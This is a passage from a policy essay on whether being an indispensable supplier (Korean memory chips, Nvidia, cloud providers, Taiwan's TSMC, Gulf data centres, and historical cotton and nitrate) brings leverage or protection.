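President Lee Jae Myung has used this strength as an argument. At a summit in August 2025, he called South Korean high-bandwidth memory essential to the American lead in AI, DIGITIMES reports. The following January, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers with tariffs of up to 100 percent unless they produced more in the United States. Lee answered that these chipmakers had "a monopoly of 80 to 90%", so American buyers would pay most of the tariff (BusinessWorld, 2026).

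An indispensable supplier can argue against a tariff without threatening anyone, because customers who cannot switch have to pay it. *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows* (Stan, 2026) notes that a tariff on memory would make American data centres more expensive. Direct sales to the United States made up only 8 percent of South Korea's chip exports in 2025, according to Asia News Network's *When the chips are down*. But this figure understates American dependence, because memory for American AI processors often goes to Taiwan first for packaging at TSMC.

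So far the argument has won South Korea equal treatment. In October 2025 Washington promised South Korean chips terms no less favourable than those of competitors, which Stan describes as parity, not exemption. Taiwan's terms are more concrete. Taiwanese companies that build American plants may import chips duty-free, up to 2.5 times the planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times the new capacity afterwards. South Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said in September 2026 that his country might get similar terms, Kwon reported, but Seoul and Washington had not settled them.

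Export controls have gone worse for South Korea. SK Hynix wanted to install more American equipment at its flash memory plant in Dalian, China. Revenue from Dalian would have helped its subsidiary Solidigm build two plants in New York State for about $45 billion. The Commerce Department worried that the equipment would expand or improve the Chinese plant and did not grant the export licences (Lee, 2026, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*). Solidigm has now dropped the New York plants, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026).

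The offer of a $45 billion investment was therefore not enough to get the licences. Neither SK Hynix nor the South Korean government seems to have linked the licences to supplies of high-bandwidth memory, which would have given South Korea much more leverage but at much greater risk. Washington has also used South Korea's chokepoint for its own ends by extending American export controls to high-bandwidth memory. *Memory Serves*, published by KEI, a Washington institute registered as an agent of a South Korean state body, warns that this could leave South Korea in an awkward position between the United States and China.

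#### Washington's reply

In late November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed a tariff that would bring the total rate on South Korean goods to 15 percent. It warned that the rate could reach 25 percent if talks failed to settle American complaints about an oversupply of chips (Yi 2026, *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme*). In the official notice, it objects that two South Korean companies hold more than 70 percent of the DRAM market.

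Yet the new tariff would not apply to chips, because a different trade law covers them. Ahn (2026) points out in the Korean newspaper ETNews that the burden would fall on other exporters. This looks like the advantage of threatening a government in Clayton and colleagues' model. A tariff on memory would hurt American buyers, so Washington threatens industries that it can hurt with less harm to the United States, and leaves Seoul to weigh the damage to those industries against its chip policy.

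South Korea could in theory respond by restricting memory exports, but there is no sign that it has threatened to. Samsung and SK Hynix would lose extraordinary profits and break agreements with their best customers, and the country relies on American troops for its defence.

The companies' interests may also differ from their government's. In August 2026 SK Hynix began building a $4 billion plant in Indiana that will package high-bandwidth memory, with mass production planned for the second half of 2029. In December President Trump said that companies without American plants could face tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry. Building in America helps SK Hynix avoid tariffs and get closer to its customers, but Seoul can no longer withhold a production stage that has moved abroad. Lee's government is backing a new chip cluster in the southwest of the country instead. The most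 important stage, making advanced memory chips, is staying in South Korea for now, since neither company had plans in July 2026 to do it in the United States.

### Nvidia and the argument for dependence

The American government and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, have both argued for deliberately making Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Most developers write AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to Huawei's processors means rewriting much of that software. Nvidia argues that if Chinese developers can keep buying its chips, they will stay on CUDA, and Huawei will struggle to build a rival platform. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, argued against export limits, saying they would isolate American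 companies and open markets to Chinese competitors.

This is the cheap-export strategy from Clayton and colleagues' earlier work. The argument is serious, but it depends on Nvidia's sales taking customers away from Huawei, which may not have enough chips for the customers it already has. According to a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) analysis, Huawei would produce about 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027, even if its 2025 output were double the highest public estimate and kept growing fast. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027.

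If Huawei can sell everything it makes, Nvidia's chips simply add to China's computing power. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 processor help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term and do not achieve their stated purpose.

Nvidia could make two arguments against a ban on its sales to China. The first is that China is close to catching up in chipmaking. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said it was only "nanoseconds behind", a claim that Chris McGuire, a former American official, rejects in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. The second and better argument concerns software. Even while Huawei is short of chips, it needs many programmers to use its platform, find its faults and write tools for it, and a ban on Nvidia sends them to Huawei. The disagreement is therefore about whether production or software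 holds Huawei back more. On production, the published estimates favour Nvidia's critics by a wide margin.

#### Two governments in the way

Dependence also requires customers who expect the supply to continue. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a processor Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. It allowed them again three months later, then said it would take 15 percent of the revenue, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The legality of this payment was also uncertain, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a statute bars the government from charging for export licences, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes. Chinese companies could not plan several years of development around such an unpredictable supply.

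Beijing has warned Chinese companies against buying American chips, and the model of firms and governments helps explain why. Each Chinese developer would probably be better off with Nvidia, but each one that stays with Nvidia makes Huawei's platform a little less useful to everyone else. The Chinese government has a reason to consider this effect, while a single company does not. Creating dependence would work best on a country whose government left such decisions to its companies, which makes China a poor target for the strategy.

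A chip keeps working after its maker stops selling. A new American ban would therefore hurt Chinese developers gradually, as their processors became outdated. Even if those developers came to depend on American chips, Washington would have less immediate leverage than it would with a service it could switch off.

By late 2026 American policy was moving in two directions. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies using American AI chips through data centres abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that exporters will also need licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia,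 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and have 90 days to obtain them for existing deals. Jensen Huang, the best-known advocate of selling to China, had resigned as Nvidia's CEO four days before the rule was issued (PBS News, *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026).

Nvidia has little leverage of its own in China, even though it may be the hardest company in AI to replace. Washington decides what it can sell there, and Beijing influences whether Chinese customers can buy it.

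### Cloud providers and their promises

A cloud provider, unlike a chipmaker, can stop its service at once. European ministries and companies rent much of their computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which must obey American law. They worry mainly about the American government, since the providers themselves have strong reasons to keep serving them.

That worry became more concrete in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the Trump administration imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. In June Anton Carniaux, a Microsoft executive, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach the American government without French consent, but said this had not happened.

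To reassure its customers, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised in April 2025 that the company would go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and would write this promise into its contracts with European governments. Microsoft also promised to keep copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if it ever had to stop those services. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany, with its own German company and staff who live in the EU.

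The promise to sue offers less protection than it seems to, because a company generally has to obey an order until a judge suspends it. After the American order to Anthropic in June 2026, Europeans lost access to the company's best models for nearly three weeks. A hospital or tax office that runs on American servers could not wait that long. Amazon also still owns its German company, so an order to the parent might apply to the subsidiary.

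The Swiss copies matter more because they could shorten the time a customer needs to find a replacement, if the partners have the staff and computers to run the code. They also show how a company's interests can differ from its government's. Microsoft wants European customers to feel safe enough to stay, but anything that really makes them safe reduces what Washington could gain by threatening to cut them off. Clayton and colleagues' case for restraint was about promises made by the state, but here only the company has made one.

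European governments face the same problem with American cloud providers that Beijing faces with Nvidia. An American provider may be the best choice for each customer, but every customer that leaves a European provider weakens it for the rest. The British provider UKCloud collapsed in such a market. Europe's governments are much less willing than China's to tell companies what to buy, so they mostly try to solve the problem with subsidies and their own purchases.

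### When the needed company becomes the target

Companies that others cannot do without earn high profits, and governments notice. In June 2026 Rick Switzer, the deputy US Trade Representative, reportedly told South Korea's trade minister that the US deserved a share of Samsung's and SK Hynix's profits because American purchases had helped create them. The account in *US seeks share of Korean chipmakers' 'excess profits'* (Lee, 2026) rests on an unnamed industry source and an unnamed official, and the South Korean trade ministry said it knew nothing about the matter. Still, the claim resembles the 15 percent that Washington sought from Nvidia's sales to China. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, a great power with spare leverage uses it to extract money in this way.

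A government can also put pressure on its own supplier. Anthropic provided its Claude models to the US Defense Department and asked for assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that officials had threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. He said they had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

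The Pentagon was able to choose the supply-chain designation because other companies were willing to sell it similar models. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the military within days. Anthropic was useful to the Pentagon but not indispensable by the definition used here. Its case therefore shows how a government treats an important supplier that sets conditions, but not how the Pentagon would have treated one it could not replace. The threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that compulsion was an option.

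Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had used two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

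The government argued that the military must decide how to use its tools within the law. It also argued that a supplier able to influence its models was a security risk because it could interfere with them. The appeals court's majority accepted the security argument. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views, and that it had sought limits on only two uses. It also said it could not change a model once the military had installed it on classified systems.

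Each side has a reasonable point. No army wants a weapon that its maker could alter during a war. But if that was the government's main concern, it could simply have stopped buying from Anthropic. The designation went further by marking the company as a danger to others, which gives its competitors good reason to ask for less.

The appeals court's reasoning could also apply well beyond Anthropic. A supplier has leverage only if it can withhold or change what it supplies, and the majority treated the ability to influence a product as a reason to exclude the supplier. European governments could make the same argument about American cloud providers, and Beijing could make it about Nvidia. Ukraine's partners might eventually make it about the drone footage that Kyiv keeps on its own servers. Customers have a stronger case for paying someone else to replace a supplier when it visibly keeps this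 kind of control.

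## Protection: does being needed deter attack?

Taiwan would gain little by threatening to withhold chips from the United States, because it buys American weapons and might one day need American troops. Taiwan hopes instead that being needed will bring it protection. In *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, Roger Chifeng Liu traces this idea to a book by the journalist Craig Addison, who argued that the United States and other advanced economies would want to prevent any attack that cut off their supply of electronics. The argument, known as the silicon shield, has four steps.

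1. An attack on Taiwan would stop its chip production.
2. China would lose heavily if production stopped.
3. The United States would intervene to protect its supply of chips.
4. Beijing believes that both of these things would happen.

The losses China would suffer and possible American intervention are separate reasons for Beijing not to attack. Either might be enough to deter it, but only if Beijing believes the risk is real.

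### Could an invader run the factories?

An invader would probably capture factories that it could not operate. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, list what TSMC's most advanced production lines need from abroad, including ASML's lithography machines with German lasers and mirrors, mostly American design software, and Japanese chemicals. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force", and ASML and TSMC have reportedly prepared a way to disable the lithography machines remotely. McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan*, also expects that an invasion would cut China off from the inputs it would need to restart production.

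Chip production depends on distant suppliers even in peacetime. Chip factories use helium, and Qatar produced 34 percent of the world's supply until the war with Iran forced it to stop in 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026).

Beijing could also apply pressure without invading. Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* imagines a quarantine in which Chinese "safety escorts" turn ships away from Taiwan, insurers warn shippers off and most air cargo stops. Food and fuel run low, and the White House refuses to send its forces through the closed area. The heads of China's state chip fund and of SMIC then call TSMC's chairman. Because no soldier has entered a factory, TSMC's foreign suppliers would have to decide whether to cut off a customer that is still in business. Pham and Scholten reply that the threat of losing foreign inputs could deter a quarantine too, if governments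 make clear in advance which Chinese actions would trigger a cutoff. They agree that the threat works best against an invasion.

### What China would lose

China's need for TSMC is shrinking. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having foreign foundries make their advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. This suggests that China does not badly want TSMC's output. Pham and Scholten point out that American export controls force China to replace foreign components anyway, so it would lose less from an attack than before.

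China would still lose ordinary chips. Taiwan makes more than a third of the world's logic chips of all generations, according to an American government estimate that Roger Liu cites. A war would also bring sanctions, lost trade and many deaths. These are good reasons to expect restraint, but they do not support the silicon shield, because Beijing would face them even if Taiwan made no chips.

Losses on both sides can also encourage an attacker that expects its rival to lose more. An op-ed in Townhall (2025), also published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that China will accept damage to the global supply chain because it calculates that the United States depends on that chain more than China does. Outsiders can only infer what Beijing calculates, but if the op-ed is right, Beijing could threaten Taiwan's factories to put pressure on Washington.

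### Would the United States fight for chips?

American dependence on Taiwan has grown with AI. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers there and that OpenAI has turned to TSMC to make its first in-house chip. Roger Liu cites studies estimating that a major disruption could raise American logic chip prices by more than half and seriously impair military readiness. TSMC also makes chips for the F-35 fighter.

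These are strong reasons to prevent a war, but weaker reasons to join one that has already begun. If an invasion stops the factories, sending the navy will not restart them, and a battle for the island may destroy them. The United States might still fight for other reasons, such as its credibility with Japan, but the chips would then add little reason to do so. In 1861 the Confederacy similarly hoped that Britain's need for cotton would bring it into the American Civil War, but Britain stayed out.

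American opinion is divided. McCallion, writing for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, argues that the supply of chips does not justify defending Taiwan. He also doubts that Washington can deter Beijing if Beijing concludes that only force can achieve reunification. The title of Goldstein (2026), *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, expresses a related worry. The American government deliberately leaves open whether it would fight for Taiwan. President Trump has said he expects the United States to have 50 percent of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029, which would reduce the need to fight.

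### What Beijing believes

Public statements reveal little about how much Taiwan's chips matter to Beijing, because a leader trying to appear determined would play down economic costs even if they worried him. When Xi Jinping met Trump in May 2026, during a trade truce, Chinese state media reported that he warned of conflict if Washington mishandled Taiwan, which he called the most important issue between the two countries. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing wants unification regardless of any economic benefit, and that Xi has tied his personal legacy to it.

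The long peace does not settle whether the silicon shield works either. The shield would explain why China has not invaded Taiwan, but so would the American navy, the difficulty of landing an army across a wide strait, and China's hope of winning Taiwan over by other means, all of which existed before TSMC became important.

### Comparing crises

In *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), published in the *Review of International Political Economy*, Pham and Scholten look for broader evidence in past crises. They compare ordinary trade with trade in global value chains, where firms in several countries each carry out one stage of making a product. An older theory holds that trade prevents war because both sides would lose by fighting. Pham and Scholten expect value chains to prevent war much more effectively, because a conqueror cannot seize the stages that take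 place elsewhere.

They examined all international crises and whether each one escalated, using a method called qualitative comparative analysis. The researcher records whether each case had certain features, such as heavy ordinary trade or shared value chains, and then looks for combinations of features that regularly go with a given outcome. Suppose that in 20 crises the two sides shared value chains, and 18 of those ended without fighting. The combination would go with restraint 90 percent of the time. If 120 crises in all ended without fighting, it would account for only 15 percent of them. (These numbers are invented.)

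Pham and Scholten conclude that value chains overall make conflict less likely. What two states trade, and whether those goods are at chokepoints, matters more than how much they trade. By their reasoning, a country that exports $1 billion of irreplaceable lithography optics is safer than one that exports $10 billion of ordinary steel. Russia could invade Ukraine and redirect its energy exports with manageable disruption because it could find other buyers for its oil and gas.

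This is evidence against the simple claim that more trade means more safety, but the method cannot show that value chains caused the restraint. Countries that share complex production are often rich, and many are allies, so they have other reasons not to fight. Researchers can add such features to the comparison, but each one splits the crises into smaller groups, until some contain few cases or none.

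If value chains stop many disputes from becoming crises, looking only at crises also misses the chains' main benefit. The crises that do occur despite shared production may involve unusually determined governments, whose behaviour is a poor guide to that of other governments.

Taiwan is also an unusual case, because probably few past crises involved a government that claimed its main supplier's territory. Pham and Scholten add a case study of Taipei, Beijing and Washington, but it can only illustrate their theory, because nobody has attacked yet.

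#### A factory that needs nothing from abroad

Pham and Scholten explain their mechanism with a thought experiment in which TSMC can make its best chips using only Taiwanese inputs. China could then seize the factories, run them, and reach the technological frontier in one step, which would make Taiwan a more attractive target. Japan seized the oil fields of Southeast Asia in the Second World War for a similar reason, since controlling the fields gave it the oil.

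On one account, TSMC's real protection is the network of foreign suppliers behind it, called a "silicon testudo" after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. On this view, Taiwan is safer because ASML, Zeiss and the American software companies are indispensable to TSMC, and not only because TSMC is indispensable to everyone else.

The thought experiment explains well why China would gain little by capturing the factories, but it assumes that China would attack to get them. A government that attacked over sovereignty might accept the loss of the factories. One that wanted to deny chips to the United States would be satisfied if they stood idle, so the network would not deter it.

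Taiwan's chipmakers also depend on Chinese gallium and germanium. The Stimson Center notes that China's germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. Beijing can therefore pressure TSMC through the same kind of dependence that is supposed to protect the company.

Pham and Scholten think American policy is weakening the network, because export controls push China towards self-sufficiency, and subsidies for US factories reduce the American stake in Taiwan. They admit that their advice to limit such controls depends on when war is most likely. If it is most likely within a few years, slowing China now may be worth more than keeping it dependent for longer. They cite assessments that China will not have a working EUV machine of its own before 2030.

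### When scarce factories attract trouble

Anything that one side in a rivalry badly needs is a natural target for the other. Roger Liu writes that the concentration of production gives advanced economies a reason to protect Taiwan, but also invites others to coerce the island or even seize its factories first.

A fast AI race makes this problem worse. Pham and Scholten cite figures showing that the United States has 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 15 percent. If Beijing believed that whichever country led in AI over the next few years would gain a lasting advantage, it might be willing to lose its own access to Taiwanese chips to stop the American supply. It could do this without invading, by sabotaging a power line or a chemical plant, which would take far fewer resources and be easier to deny.

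Denial would take time to work, because the chips American companies already own would keep running. It would mainly stop the United States from adding more. That would help Beijing a lot if it expected the race to last several years, but very little if it expected the race to be decided within months.

Dependence can also make a protector resent the country it protects. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called for the United States to make half of the chips it needs and Taiwan the other half. He argued that Washington could hardly protect Taiwan while Taiwan made nearly all of them. Contrary to the silicon shield argument, he treated American dependence as an obstacle to defending the island. Taiwan's government rejected the proposed split. The Stimson Center reports that Washington's forceful approach to moving production has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States.

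### Arizona

The two governments signed a trade agreement in January 2026. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government promised them another $250 billion in credit. In return, Washington lowered its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent and let companies that build American plants import some chips duty-free. TSMC has separately pledged up to $165 billion for its site in Arizona.

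The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term, a goal Taiwan's government has called impossible. By early 2026, one of TSMC's six planned Arizona factories was running. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the rest will open soon enough to matter much in the AI race, because the sites are short of workers and water.

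If Washington did reach 40 percent, the United States could still lose up to 60 percent of its supply in a war. But it would presumably give its remaining chips to weapons makers, hospitals and the leading AI companies first, so the shortage would fall on the users the government worried about least. Securing 40 percent of the supply could therefore reduce the country's reason to fight by much more than 40 percent.

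#### Does investment bind the ally?

Juan Fernando Herrera Ramos, a lawyer who lives in Taiwan, argues in Ketagalan Media that the Arizona factories strengthen the shield because American workers, investors and politicians now have a stake in Taiwanese chipmaking and would suffer from instability in the strait. He adds that Arizona makes 4-nanometre chips while Taiwan has begun mass-producing 2-nanometre ones, so the most valuable knowledge stays in Taiwan.

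A stake in an Arizona factory ties the United States to Taiwan only while the factory needs Taiwanese engineers, research and packaging. If the factory could run by itself, its investors would not need Taiwan to be safe, and might even profit if a war removed their competitors. Senior Taiwanese science officials seem to agree, since they argue that research on the newest processes should remain on the island. Pham and Scholten accept a TSMC factory in Arizona as a sensible hedge, but oppose trying to rebuild the whole supply chain in the United States.

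Phillips (2026) is more pessimistic in *From Unconditional to Conditional*, a master's thesis at Dartmouth College. He counts factories abroad among the main causes of the shield's decline, along with Trump's transactional view of American commitments, and expects a period of vulnerability from 2027 to 2030. He agrees that TSMC's technological lead may last through it.

Production in Arizona probably changes little for the next few years, because one working factory cannot replace Taiwan. The risk grows if the newest processes and the packaging move there too. Beijing might act before that happens if it thought American dependence made Washington more cautious, or wait until afterwards if it thought dependence made Washington more likely to fight.

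*How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes Taiwan's bet on swarms of drones as well as chips. Drones would protect the island by making an invasion harder to carry out, even if nobody needed its exports.

### American data centres in the Gulf

There has been no war over Taiwan to test the silicon shield, but a war in 2026 tested a similar hope in the Gulf. Governments there had invited American companies to build data centres, and CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes the expectation that computing power would tie Washington to the region as oil once did. The largest project is a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion cluster, and OpenAI was to be its first tenant.

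The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had to side with the United States to gain this position. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. Responsible Statecraft reports that the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain also had to phase out Huawei hardware.

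#### What Iran hit

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* recounts that Iran retaliated mainly against the Gulf states. Iranian drones reached Amazon's data centres on the second day of the war.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Event | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
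| 1 March | UAE | Drones struck two Amazon data centres | Amazon |
| Early March | Bahrain | A drone strike nearby damaged an Amazon data centre | Amazon |
| April | Bahrain | A second group of Amazon facilities failed, and the whole region went offline | Amazon |
| April | UAE | Iran threatened Stargate UAE in a video showing its supposed location | Iran, which published the video |
| 21 July | Bahrain | Iran said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main site | Nobody except Iran |

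Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that the strikes damaged Amazon's buildings and cut power, and that water from firefighting did further harm. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that one can fail without taking down the others, but the damage in Bahrain spread across several zones. In September the company said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three zones in the UAE. Most customers had already moved elsewhere.

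Iran's July claim that it destroyed Amazon's data hub in Bahrain is doubtful. Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months, so the outage doesn't support the claim, and TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation.

#### Why the data centres did not protect their hosts

Hosting American data centres did not stop Iran from attacking. The simplest explanation is that Iran did not use them, so it lost nothing when they failed. Some Chinese companies still buy chips from Taiwan, which gives Beijing at least a small reason to keep the factories there running. That reason will weaken if China finishes moving its chipmaking away from TSMC.

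Iran also saw the sites as part of the American war effort. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* reports that Iran said it struck in Bahrain to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military runs some AI systems on Amazon's cloud, but the military role of these buildings remains unclear because cloud work can run in many places and the military has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations.

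The Gulf was not indispensable either. Amazon told its customers to move to the United States, Europe or Asia, and most did. The Gulf states had about 2 gigawatts of data centre capacity, far less than they planned. The attacks are therefore weak evidence of how an irreplaceable supplier would fare, but they show that valuable American property does not by itself deter an enemy of the United States.

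The data centres may even have made their hosts less safe. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that Iran attacked Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait less fiercely, and that those countries had hedged more between the powers. Officials in the region are asking whether siding with Washington made them safer or made them targets. Iran published a list of 29 technology targets across Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, including sites of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, also had a list of target companies, and Responsible Statecraft notes that G42 was one of only two non-American companies on it.

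This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data centres, because the UAE and Bahrain also established diplomatic relations with Israel in 2020, which the three other states had not done when the war began. Iran had enough reasons to attack both countries even without data centres. The target lists are better evidence that AI facilities attracted attacks on themselves than that they caused the war to spread to the Gulf.

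#### Defending a data centre

Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that the attacks have not ended the Gulf's AI ambitions, because the region still has cheap energy, patient government money and a good location for serving South Asia and East Africa. He also concludes from the region's air defence record that defending data centres is feasible. By 6 May, 150 of the 2,201 ballistic missiles and 253 of the 5,208 drones Iran had launched had hit something.

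The same figures can support a gloomier view. About 5 percent of the drones got through. If each drone independently had that chance, sending 14 at one site would give an even chance of at least one hit, and sending 45 would give a 90 percent chance. Defences around a particular building may be better than average, and one hit may not destroy a large site. But a drone costs far less than a $30 billion cluster, and the attacker can choose when to send more.

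Emirati officials have responded by redesigning the campus. They will probably spread it across the country instead of building it on one site near an air base that hosts American troops. They are also considering putting some facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

Taking sides has still brought the UAE some benefit. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* says the American government has, on paper, granted the UAE all the access to technology it asked for, even as the war continued. Alhurra saw no sign of a large withdrawal of technology investment. Private customers have been more hesitant. *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the Abu Dhabi campus.

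## How long such positions have lasted

Most of Amazon's customers left its Gulf data centres within months of the first Iranian strikes, because they could rent the same service elsewhere. Buyers of cotton, nitrate and rubber once found it much harder to switch suppliers. These cases can be compared on four points: the supplier's peak share, what it wanted, what ended or preserved its position, and how long that position lasted.

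### Cotton

In 1861 the slave states of the American South supplied about 80 percent of Britain's raw cotton, and cotton was Britain's largest industry. *British cotton and the American Civil War* (Powell, 2021) estimates that the industry produced 12 percent of national income and 38 percent of exports, and that a sixth of the population relied on it. When most of the slave states broke away to form the Confederacy, their leaders thought British dependence on cotton would force Britain to recognise them as an independent country.

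Britain declared itself neutral in May 1861, and in July the Confederate states stopped exporting cotton. The Union had already begun a naval blockade, but Powell argues that it was not yet effective and that the embargo caused the sudden stop. Southerners also burned some 2.5 million bales to worsen the shortage, according to the Mississippi Department of Archives and History's *Cotton and the Civil War*. American cotton never exceeded 3 percent of British imports for the rest of the war, according to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative, a public history project in South Carolina.

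Between 1862 and 1864 British mills produced only 36 percent of the yarn the market needed, and many of their workers lost their jobs. Powell nevertheless thinks Britain was never likely to recognise the Confederacy, because five-sixths of the population did not depend on cotton and was doing well. According to a Macmillan history textbook, Britain was also selling weapons to the Union and buying its grain. Recognition would have put that trade at risk and might have led to war with the Union, so it would have harmed Britain more than the loss of cotton did.

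Historians disagree about how much British cotton stocks mattered. The Mississippi Department of Archives and History says bumper crops had left Britain with a surplus, which delayed the worst of the shortage until late 1862. Powell argues that merchants held only the stock that a long-distance trade always needs, and that they sold it because they expected a short war. On either view, British mills still had cotton during the first months of the embargo, when the Confederacy was pressing hardest for recognition.

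The Confederacy got more from selling cotton than from withholding it. Cotton paid for British rifles and warships, and in 1863 it backed a bond meant to raise £3 million in Europe. The South's position in the cotton trade outlasted the Confederacy. Britain turned to India, Egypt and Brazil for cotton during the war, but by 1880 American exports had passed their 1860 level, and the United States remained the world's largest exporter until 1937.

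### Chilean nitrate

Sodium nitrate, a mineral from the Atacama Desert, was the main commercial fertiliser of the late nineteenth century and an ingredient of explosives. Peru and Bolivia owned the deposits. When they tried to control the British and Chilean companies that mined them, Chile went to war, won, and annexed the nitrate regions in 1883. By the 1890s Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the nitrogen used in the world, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*.

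Chile used its position to raise money through an export tax. Carrera Galleguillos (2020), in *Quasi-experiments in Competition and Public Policy*, calculates that the tax brought in about 45 percent of government revenue between 1885 and 1914. To raise prices, the mining companies formed five cartels between 1884 and 1909, which cut output by about 18 percent on average. Higher prices attracted newcomers. During the two best-organised cartels, the number of new plants rose from five a year to nine, and Carrera Galleguillos estimates that the existing members would have earned about 40 percent more if they had kept the newcomers out. But no other country had comparable deposits, so the new plants also opened in Chile and did not reduce the world's dependence on it.

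Synthetic production ended Germany's dependence on Chilean nitrate. In 1913 Germany took about a third of Chile's nitrate exports. That year its industry began making ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and another process turned the ammonia into nitric acid for explosives. After war broke out in 1914, the Allied blockade cut off the Chilean supply, and Germany expanded synthetic production as fast as it could. 1914-1918-online repeats the judgement that without synthetic production Germany would have run out of munitions and lost the war by 1915.

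Chile was neutral and had not threatened anyone, but it lost Germany, its largest customer, because the British navy controlled the sea route. The cutoff gave Germany a reason to build a replacement, which it kept after the war. A supplier can therefore lose its position because of a blockade it had no part in.

Allied demand pushed Chilean exports to a peak of almost three million tons in 1916, which hid the damage for a while. German synthetic output overtook Chile's by the early 1930s, and Chile's share of world nitrate production fell to 15 percent by 1950, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The world that saltpetre built*. *El fin del ciclo de expansión del salitre en Chile*, by González Miranda, Calderón Gajardo and Artaza Barrios, dates the structural crisis to 1919, though many historians blame the Great Depression. If the 1919 date is right, the industry was in serious trouble only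 six years after the first commercial ammonia plant opened.

### Natural rubber

#### Brazil

The best rubber tree grew wild in the Amazon, and Brazil sold almost 90 percent of the world's traded rubber until about 1900. The Brazilian government tried to stop the seeds from leaving the country. In 1876 an Englishman, Henry Wickham, smuggled 70,000 of them to London, where botanists raised 2,800 plants and sent them to Asia.

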